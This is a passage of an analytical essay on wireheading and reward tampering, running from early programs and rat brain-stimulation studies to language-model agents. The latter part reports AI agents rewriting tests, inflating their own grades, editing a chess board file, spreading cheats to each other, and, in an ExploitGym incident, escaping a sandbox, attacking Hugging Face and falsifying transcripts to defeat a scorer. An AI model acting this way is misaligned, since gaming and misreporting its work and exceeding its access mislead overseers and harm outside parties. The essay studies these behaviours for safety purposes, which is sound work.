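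Eurisko was also good at gaming. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game in which a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko found new loopholes and won again in 1982. (Lenat wanted to win, so the program was gaming the organisers' rules and not his.)

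The agents in the *AIXIjs* demonstration and in the tests by Majha and colleagues were much better planners than Eurisko, but their designers had made the takeover easy. The agents only had to step on one tile, and they knew the layout of the maze from the start. Majha and colleagues ran four versions, in which the tile replaced the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the observation function, and the agents chose to wirehead in all four. These clear cases of tampering confirm that a planner will take an opportunity it can foresee, but they are not evidence that it could discover one for itself in a less convenient environment.

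Two other well-known cases are better described as gaming. The boat-racing program that circled for points exploited a badly chosen reward, and Majha and colleagues classify it that way. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI described a simulated robot that learned to grasp objects from human ratings. It put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The camera worked normally, and the robot changed only what was in front of it. Still, this is closer to tampering than the boat race is, because the robot got its reward by misleading the raters. Neither behavior required the program to represent the fact that it had a grader.

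These cases weaken the claim that lack of ability has protected reward channels. Eurisko's rule was about as simple as an agent can be, and it succeeded because it needed only one edit to change the record. The Atari programs were safe mainly because their designers had given them no action that could edit the score directly.

### More capable agents with a flawed reward

Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic test of what happens as agents improve. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a convenient stand-in for what the designer wants, and then measured a true reward that was not used in training. They tried nine proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

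In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a particular size, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. In one traffic task, cars joined a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway could go faster. This raised the average speed, but it also made the average journey longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

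Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities, each in one setting. Finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulation lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More frequent testing for infection, which gave the pandemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth flying raised both rewards at first but later lowered the true one. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, but the agents still found ways to raise the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

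The sudden drops make failures harder to anticipate. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compared an agent's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

Larger networks did no damage in four of the nine cases, and in one version of Riverraid they improved the true reward along with the proxy. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the diabetes task, the larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk and count as failures only because their treatment cost more. Most importantly, every case was gaming, since none of these agents could alter the program that computed its reward. The study is good evidence that capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, but only indirect evidence about tampering.

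### What would count against the argument

The argument that limited capability has hidden wireheading can be tested once the abilities an agent needs for tampering are specified. One objection is that nothing could refute the argument, because tampering would count as confirmation and good behavior would be taken as a sign that the agent was too weak. *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated online essay, remarked that relatively little experimental evidence bore directly on the issue, which made this objection harder to answer.

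| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Weak learners will tamper if it takes one easy step and pays more than the task | Learners that try the step many times in training and then abandon it |
| With the same opportunity and the same gain, tampering increases as agents get better at modelling the grader, searching and planning | Rates that stay level or fall as these abilities improve |
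| A longer or better guarded route stops weak agents before strong ones | Barriers that stop both equally, or strong agents first |
| Training on reward makes a model more likely to tamper | No difference between otherwise similar models with and without it |
| Agents that know the route, can carry it out and would gain reward by it will usually take it | Agents that meet all these conditions and consistently decline |

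Eurisko and the small language models that graded their own answers support the prediction about weak learners. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examined the effect of training by comparing two related DeepSeek models. The hacking rate was 0.6% for the ordinary version and 13.9% for one with additional reinforcement learning, according to the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review treats this result as suggestive because it covers a single family of models.

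The evidence on capability is mixed. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared only once a model had a measurable grasp of how its evaluator worked, which fits the argument. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models hacked less, though they still hacked. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time.

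A defender of the argument can reply that stronger models solve more tasks honestly and so have less to gain from hacking. This follows from the takeover inequality, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that hacking may have moved to harder tasks. But the reply is an evasion unless some result could refute it. A fair test would give each model tasks that it solves honestly at the same rate, say half the time, and the same opportunity to tamper. If the stronger models still tampered no more than the weaker ones, the reply would fail. These benchmarks also include a good deal of gaming, so counting tampering separately would be more informative.

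The argument predicts that agents meeting every condition will take over their reward, whereas Tomasik expected some to be clever enough to refuse. Consistent refusals would support his view, unless the agents suspected a test, since an agent that does may decline now because it expects a better opportunity later. Amodei and colleagues proposed planting weaknesses as trip wires to catch agents that exploit them, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid them. Good behaviour is therefore most informative in agents that can tamper but cannot yet tell when they are being tested. For agents that can tell, much of the objection applies again, and researchers would need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

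## Why people and animals seldom take over their own reward systems

People have most of the abilities needed to take over their own reward systems. They know that reward is a process in the brain, they can plan for decades, and surgeons have known roughly where to place an electrode since the 1950s. Yet hardly anyone has had one implanted for pleasure. Yampolskiy argued that this is because people cannot easily access their own reward systems. If that is the whole explanation, people and animals should take over these systems once someone gives them access. Evidence on this comes from experiments on rats, a few patients with implanted electrodes, and the long history of drug use.

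### What keeps the reward system out of reach

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns about the world and makes plans. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, issues reward. An Asterisk magazine essay on his work describes the second part as a mostly fixed set of rules that evolution produced.

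The planning part has no direct control over these rules, so nobody can decide to find hunger pleasant. Comforting beliefs are nearly as hard to fake, and Tomasik points out that no wiring runs from the brain's control centres to the connections that store beliefs. An animal fleeing a predator cannot make itself believe it is relaxing on a beach. People do have some indirect influence. Byrnes cannot cry at will, for example, but he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

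Physical barriers block the other routes to the reward system. The skull keeps out wires. The blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed lining in the brain's blood vessels, keeps out most molecules, but nicotine, alcohol, cocaine and heroin can cross it.

Even a successful shortcut may not stay rewarding for long. Food loses its appeal to an animal that has just eaten, and many drugs have less effect with repeated use (tolerance). In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues mention that existing drugs have a limited ability to keep providing rewarding experiences, which is one reason most people do not put drugs before everything else. Electrical brain stimulation avoids at least the first limit. According to *On the neural computation of utility*, a review by the neuroscientist Peter Shizgal, rats will work for stimulation without prior deprivation, and having just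 received some does not deter them.

Natural selection should also work against shortcuts. An animal that prefers a drug to food and sex leaves fewer offspring, so where the drug is common, Tomasik expects evolution to favour animals that find it less rewarding. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, speculate that species able to stimulate themselves may have died out. But selection can only act on shortcuts that an animal's ancestors encountered, which did not include electrodes or syringes.

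Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argue in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997) that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. These drugs act directly on old brain mechanisms and bypass the processing that normally ties a feeling to something useful in the world. This falsely signals to the brain that something very good for survival or reproduction has happened.

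### Rats with access

Olds and Milner reported the original experiments with rats and electrodes in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Many later accounts add that the rats pressed the lever until they starved. Turchin and Denkenberger write that the rats died from exhaustion, and also credit Olds and Milner with showing that rats will press a lever for cocaine to the point of starvation. Olds and Milner used electricity, not cocaine. *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021), a history of the subject, found that no rats died in the original experiments and that the starvation story began as a rumour.

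Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a rat that pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To reach the lever, well-fed rats would cross a grid that painfully shocked their feet, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate to get food.

How much a rat pressed the lever depended heavily on where its electrode was. The tireless rat had its electrode in the hypothalamus. Another rat, with an electrode further forward, pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session and still only about 1,000 times when it had the lever for a full day. In an early survey of 76 sites, Olds found 36 where rats sought stimulation and 11 where they avoided it. Stimulating the remaining sites had no effect on motivation.

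The starvation story does have some basis in later work. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978), 16 rats could get water only by pressing a lever during one half-hour session a day. Once the rats were used to this, the experimenters switched on a second lever, on the opposite wall, that stimulated the brain. For the next four days, eight of the rats almost completely neglected the water, while the other eight went on drinking. When Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, the rats divided in exactly the same way.

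Seven of the eight rats that neglected food and water had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a major part of the reward pathway, and the eighth had one in a region where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the other eight rats had an electrode in the bundle. The groups therefore probably behaved differently because of the strength of the signal, though Rossi and Stutz could not fully separate the effect of its strength from that of its location.

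The rats went hungry because they were busy earning stimulation, not because the current made them feel full or unwell. Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording when each rat stimulated itself, then playing back the same pattern of stimulation while only the food or water lever worked. The rats did not press significantly less for food or water than they had without stimulation.

In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) stimulated the medial forebrain bundle of 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food and water always available. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4–6% of their weight, then regained it while the stimulation continued.

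Suppose a reinforcement learning agent receives an extra reward of c at every step, whatever it does. This adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every plan, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. A reward signal changes behaviour only when it depends on what the agent does. The rats in the 2015 experiment had a stimulated reward pathway but no lever, so they had no action to repeat.

Starvation also depends on the feeding schedule. A rat that can eat for only half an hour a day has to choose between a meal and the lever. Shizgal describes how rats that have to earn all their food and stimulation in the same cage work harder to keep up their food intake but cut back on stimulation as the required number of presses goes up. Furlanetti and colleagues add that the early starvation experiments used complicated schedules of food deprivation, and that later experimenters got similar results when they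 replaced the current with other new and stressful signals. According to The Next Web, one monkey in a separate series of experiments became overweight because it sat pulling its lever all day.

Access leads many rats to take over their reward, sometimes seriously harming themselves. This takes little capability, because the experimenters had done all the difficult work and left the animal with a single easy action. Shizgal suggests that a rat can tell that the lever delivers something valuable, but not what it is. Rats treat stimulation as a substitute for either food or water, even though food and water are poor substitutes for each other.

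### People with electrodes

The American psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the brains of seriously ill patients in the early 1950s, and in the 1960s he let some of them stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. According to The Next Web, two patients known as B-10 and B-12 reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. Heath also tried to change the sexual orientation of another patient, B-19, and convinced himself without evidence that he had succeeded. His reports are a poor basis for conclusions about people in general.

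Patients who stimulate their own brains may not be doing it for pleasure. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath wrote that the button patient B-10 pressed most often made him irritable. He kept pressing it because he felt that he was about to recover a memory. Many neuroscientists now separate wanting from liking, and some think that the rats in self-stimulation experiments may also have craved the current without enjoying it. The argument about takeover depends little on whether the stimulation is pleasant, because a signal that makes an action more likely can come to control behaviour whether or not it feels good.

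Portenoy and colleagues described a better documented case in 1986, which Turchin and Denkenberger quote. Surgeons had given a woman an electrode to relieve chronic pain, and she found it also produced erotic sensations. She eventually stimulated herself throughout the day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to try to increase the current. Over two years she became almost completely inactive.

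At times, however, she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator. Each time she soon demanded it back. A pure reward maximiser would have had no reason to ask for limits, unless it expected them to bring more reward in the long run. She seems to have known that the stimulation was defeating other goals she had, but she acted on those goals only some of the time.

One patient is too few to tell how common this would be. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in many people with Parkinson's disease, usually in areas that control movement, and doctors limit how far patients can adjust the current. In a trial for severe depression, surgeons targeted a branch of the medial forebrain bundle itself, and Furlanetti and colleagues report that many patients improved quickly. Deep-brain stimulation for depression was still experimental in 2025. It also requires major surgery, which Turchin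 and Denkenberger estimated in 2018 would cost $30,000–50,000. That is enough to discourage most people who might want it for fun.

The skull may not remain the physical barrier Yampolskiy had in mind, because focused ultrasound can reach deep brain structures from outside the head. In *Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* (2025), Rezai and colleagues aimed it at the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, in eight people with severe opioid addiction. Their cravings fell after a single session and were still lower 90 days later. The study had no placebo group, and its purpose was to reduce the effect drugs already had on the reward system, not to produce pleasure.

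### What drug users show

Many people have tried drugs, but few have tried any other way around the barriers. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate how many of those who had used a drug had ever become dependent on it.

| Drug | Share of users who became dependent |
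|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

These figures probably miss some of the worst cases, since a household survey does not reach people who have died or are in prison. Still, for every drug in the table, most users had found a way to stimulate their reward system, knew how to do it again, and did not become dependent. If lack of access were all that protected people, a much larger share of users should have become dependent.

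The table may also reflect how bad drugs are as shortcuts to reward. They wear off, cost money, cause hangovers and withdrawal, and can lead to arrest. In terms of the takeover inequality, someone who refuses a second dose may simply expect less total reward from it than from a sober life. Testing whether people refuse out of restraint or because of these drawbacks would require a drug without them, which exists only in thought experiments.

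### Declining a perfect offer

In a thought experiment, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. He expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things, not merely experience doing them.

Tomasik explains the refusal with an example. Suppose a parent gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and the happiness of each of her two children a weight of 0.5. If her happiness is 6 out of 10 and each child's is 8, her life scores 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. In the machine her happiness would rise to 10, but without her each child's might fall to 3, for a total of 10 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 13, so she refuses. Once inside, she would believe that her children were perfectly happy and would give the same situation a score of 20, but she decides beforehand, based on her current beliefs. An agent that cared only about its own reward would compare 10 with 6 and enter the machine.

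It is uncertain how far people reason this way. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had always been in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about what their real lives were like, about half chose to stay. If people cared as much about reality as Nozick thought, most of them should have chosen to leave. People may therefore refuse to enter the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. That attachment would still protect them, since they start outside the machine.

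### How desires come apart from reward

Byrnes has a more mechanical explanation of why someone might decline to wirehead. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent that plans according to its desires, and a simple process that edits those desires afterward. When a reward is larger than expected, this process makes whatever the agent was thinking about more desirable. The process only reduces the gap between expected and actual reward, without any understanding of the world.

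Suppose each surprise closes half the gap between the reward a child expects and the reward she gets. If eating sweets gives a reward of 1, she will value them at 0.5 after the first, 0.75 after the second and 0.999 after the tenth. Years later she learns that sweets work by producing certain signals in her brain. By then the thought of sweets predicts the reward almost perfectly, so the gap is only about 0.001 and the thought of the signals gains almost no value of its own. She keeps wanting sweets and has no particular wish for the signals. Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers".

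Now suppose that a drug would give her a reward of 10. Before she tries it, its value to her is 0, even if she knows that figure from reading the research. A single dose raises the value to 5, five times that of sweets. Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine and feels more or less neutral when he imagines taking it, although he is confident it would cause intense feelings. On his account, people can become addicted by using cocaine but not by reading about it, because only direct experience changes the desires that decide what they do next.

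He therefore distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is wanting more reward if nothing else changes, from a strong one, which is caring only about reward. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost no one has the strong one. The dependence figures fit this fairly well, since most people who try a drug do not give up everything else for it. They also show that one experience does not usually make someone dependent, though a careless reader of the example might think it does. The theory is still largely untested, and Asterisk, which is sympathetic to it, calls it far from validated in its details.

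Herd and colleagues think this kind of protection is incomplete. They imagine an implant that makes every moment profound, beautiful and intensely pleasant. It has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs, and it switches off long enough each day for its owner to eat and stay healthy. A person would refuse the implant if they judged it by their present goals, but would accept it if they judged it by total future reward.

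Herd and colleagues say that people do some of each. Because planning takes a lot of effort, people make many decisions in a model-free way, relying on the value that ideas have picked up from past rewards. These ideas can be very abstract. For example, anyone who has enjoyed a series of new things will have learned to value the idea of a new source of pleasure. If that idea is worth 2 to the woman in the example, the drug she has never tried is already worth 2 to her, twice as much as sweets, and she may well try it unless something else holds her back.

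This correction seems right, but it is no better tested than the account it corrects. People do try drugs for the first time, and curiosity is one of the reasons.

 

### Inside the skull and outside the network

People have been protected because their actions cannot reach their reward systems, rather than because those systems are internal, which is the reason given in the argument. Human reward systems are both internal and out of reach, but in machines the location of the reward system often doesn't show whether actions can reach it. A language model's grader is outside the network, and the model's actions may still reach it easily.

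| | A person | A language model in training on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Test files, scripts, other models, human raters |
| What it takes to interfere | Surgery or drugs | Sometimes a single editing command |
| Effect of repetition | Satiety and often tolerance | None, unless designers add it |
| Origin of the safeguards | Selection over many generations | Developers, often for one training run |
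| When rewards change behaviour | Throughout life | Mostly during training |

Moving the grader into the network would not necessarily prevent wireheading. A model cannot change its own weights by thinking, just as a person cannot rewire their hypothalamus that way, but weights are stored in files that an agent with the right permissions could edit. Herd and colleagues compare an agent that can modify its own reward system to someone with a euphoric drug whose only real drawback is that it displaces their other goals. The agent need not face tolerance, withdrawal or cost, which make drugs a bad choice for people.

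The last row of the table shows a way in which the machine is at less risk than a person. A person who takes a drug may want it more the next day, but a deployed model with frozen weights learns nothing from tampering with a test, so any habit of tampering would have to come from its training or existing goals.

Byrnes's account also suggests that an agent with access to its reward channel might leave part of it alone. He describes a robot that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The robot may well learn to want the button pressed, and try to seize it. It would not necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it knew that this would produce the same reward, because it has learned to value the button and not the current. If it shorted the wire once, however, it would want to do so again. Byrnes says only that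 a robot whose owner holds a remote control for its reward might or might not want to grab the remote.

This protection lasts only until the agent tries the shortcut. People have an advantage because they can hear about a drug, see what it did to someone else and never take the first dose. But if a model tampers with its tests in one attempt out of 10,000, a training run of a million attempts will include about 100 cases of tampering, and the algorithm will reinforce each one that earns a higher reward than usual. The model cannot choose beforehand whether to be reinforced for tampering, although a model that never tampers during training never will be.

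## Language-model agents that tamper with tests, graders and scores

A language model that only answers questions has little more access to its reward than the Atari programs had to theirs. It can write text that raters like more than they should, but it cannot open the file that holds its score. Developers gave models more access by letting them run commands, edit files and browse the web. A model that writes code now often works on the same computer as the tests used to grade it. It may be able to open the script that runs those tests, or a website where someone has posted the answer.

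These models also have less to discover than earlier programs did. Eurisko's rule credited itself through a lucky edit, and nothing in the program represented a grader. A language model has read about tests, marks and cheating before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can guess that a grader exists and roughly how it works. OpenAI's models have written down such guesses during training. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reprints one in which a model considers making a checking function always return "true". Rogero also cites *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s finding that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale.

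Researchers asked early on whether small hacks lead to others, and Denison and colleagues studied this in 2024. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) lists their work among several studies in which hacking elicited by certain tasks spread to unrelated ones. Researchers have since measured cheating in many models, but they seldom count tampering separately.

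Most of the newer cases can be classified the same way as the cleaning robot's tricks, by whether the agent changed the measuring equipment or only the thing measured. An agent that rewrites a test or falsifies a log is tampering. Writing code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected outputs counts as gaming, as does looking up the answer, even by breaking in somewhere to find it, because the grader still works as before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates exploiting a judge's blind spots from altering the tests, logs and tools around it, but puts the robot that blocked its camera in the second group.

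Most of the measurements come from models with frozen weights, so they show what habits or goals a model already has. Only experiments that include training can show that reward produces those habits or goals.

### Instructions not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published hacking rates for frontier models. Rogero reproduces the rates under five versions of the prompt:

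| Prompt | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| With a request to keep to the methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| With a request not to cheat | 80% |
| With a request not to reward hack | 70% |
| With a request to take no shortcuts, because the script will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. With so few runs, the differences between the rates may be due to chance. Even so, the model hacked in 70% of runs after being explicitly asked not to, and misunderstanding does not explain this well. At most, the model may not have recognized its shortcut as a hack. The rates cover all kinds of reward hacking, so they do not show how much of it was tampering.

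Models came closer to tampering in a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a safety research group. The researchers told the models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine the models could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

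Ward describes o3 editing the file that stored the board. This file was the game itself, so a model that rearranged the pieces in it changed the thing being measured. But the file was also the record that determined who was winning, so corrupting it is hard to distinguish from tampering with the score. The models could do this with ordinary file-editing commands and didn't need to find an obscure bug.

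A larger study tested instructions more thoroughly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating accounted for about 37% of the passes. (The title exaggerates slightly, because one model did not cheat under that prompt.)

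The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating and four cheated more than before. Most of the cheating was gaming, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading answer files. Under the stricter instructions, cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. Probing is tampering only if the model changes something there, but it brings the remaining cheaters closer to the grader.

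### When a model marks its own work

In the self-grading experiment, a model learned to falsify its reward through training. Llama-3.1-8B gave its poor summaries nearly full marks. It may have inflated the grades because they set its reward, or it may have been overconfident.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compared three conditions to separate these. In the first, the model only answered, and an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of one task: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, or summarising a news story in one sentence.

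Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average measured quality. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and about 0.55 when it did not, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92.

Some of that larger part may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that gives itself 0.7 for one isn't necessarily overconfident. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two conditions, since both used the same measure.

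On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade set the reward, and near zero or negative when it did not. The paper suggests that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because a guaranteed full mark is more attractive when honest work earns a low reward. The takeover inequality also predicts this when r is low.

The other model, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The paper cites this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But the answers earned no reward in this condition, so it's more likely that the model could already do the arithmetic before training.

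Inflating the grade is tampering, because the model's judgement is used to measure its work and the model falsifies that measurement. It is also wireheading, at least on the summaries, where reward rose but quality did not. However, the experimenters gave the model control of the grading, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model would take over a grader that someone had tried to keep from it.

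### What a model learns from successful hacks

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to train its own models. According to Rogero, learning to hack sharply increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that the misbehaviour was gone.

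The wider misbehaviour fell when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, even though the hacks still earned reward. This method is called inoculation prompting. One explanation is that a model given permission learns to follow a slightly odd instruction instead of learning to break rules for reward. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it. The review also treats the hacks as a single class, so it does not show whether tampering has worse effects than gaming.

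OpenAI has described how such habits grow in its own training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. OpenAI reports that the agent found a way to access the original and copied it exactly. The grader rewarded the copy, and training reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that similar cheating had increased over the training runs it examined.

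Copying the library was gaming, since the comparison with the original worked correctly. Another agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent obtained administrator rights on its computer and changed the time from there. It too changed the thing being measured and did not change the grader, but an agent that has learned to acquire such rights has also learned much of what tampering requires. OpenAI says the vast majority of the cheating was more mundane and consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of the code.

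Users have reported similar behaviour in ordinary work, outside training and experiments. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may complain more about some faults than others, so the counts cannot show how often either behaviour occurs.

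### Cheats that spread between agents

Models can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and preregistered the design and analysis. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and only code that the instructions forbade could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

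Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, even though the record was still empty.

A further experiment traced the higher rate of cheating in teams to a sentence about the grader in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

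In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, so agents may learn from the record how to cheat as well as whether cheating is accepted.

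Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest work. The submissions were unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

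Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents whose first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem too, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared with the conversation, as one would expect of models whose weights never changed.

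Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that the model could probably have copied the cheat, because it identified the fault each time.

All of this was gaming rather than tampering, because the agents wrote code that satisfied a bad test and did not alter the test or the record. The experiments show how fast a hack can spread once one agent has found it, and a way to tamper could spread too. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to tamper, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found it, and a shared record could then pass it to the rest.

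### Reaching outside the test for a score

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running two of OpenAI's models, one of them an internal research model, escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

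OpenAI's technical report concludes that the agents were trying to pass the evaluation. It says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and classifies this as reward hacking. By this account, they attacked another company to get a high score on their assigned tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) agrees about the score but gives a different account of the plan. It reports that about 1,200 agents shared ideas on an improvised message board, largely about ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

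The agents already had a way to produce passing answers, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained improperly. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not built. Their picture of the reward channel was detailed, but this error in it made their behaviour worse.

If OpenAI is right about the motive, the break-in was gaming by extreme means. The efforts to falsify transcripts and interfere with the evaluator were attempted tampering. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used, and it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

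Many of the agents could not have passed honestly. No model has ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits the takeover inequality, in which an agent gives up little by cheating when honest work would earn almost no reward. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

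METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. An agent that wanted only its own score would have no reason to do that unless it thought it had already failed. Some of these agents did believe they were disqualified, but their motives remain unclear.

OpenAI built a new test of how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers.

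### Lower rates in the newest models

By the end of 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated on at least one independent test. On December 1, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 25 scenarios. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results.

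| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between these estimates mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its upper end almost reaches the 8.0% estimate for Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 1% and 50% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

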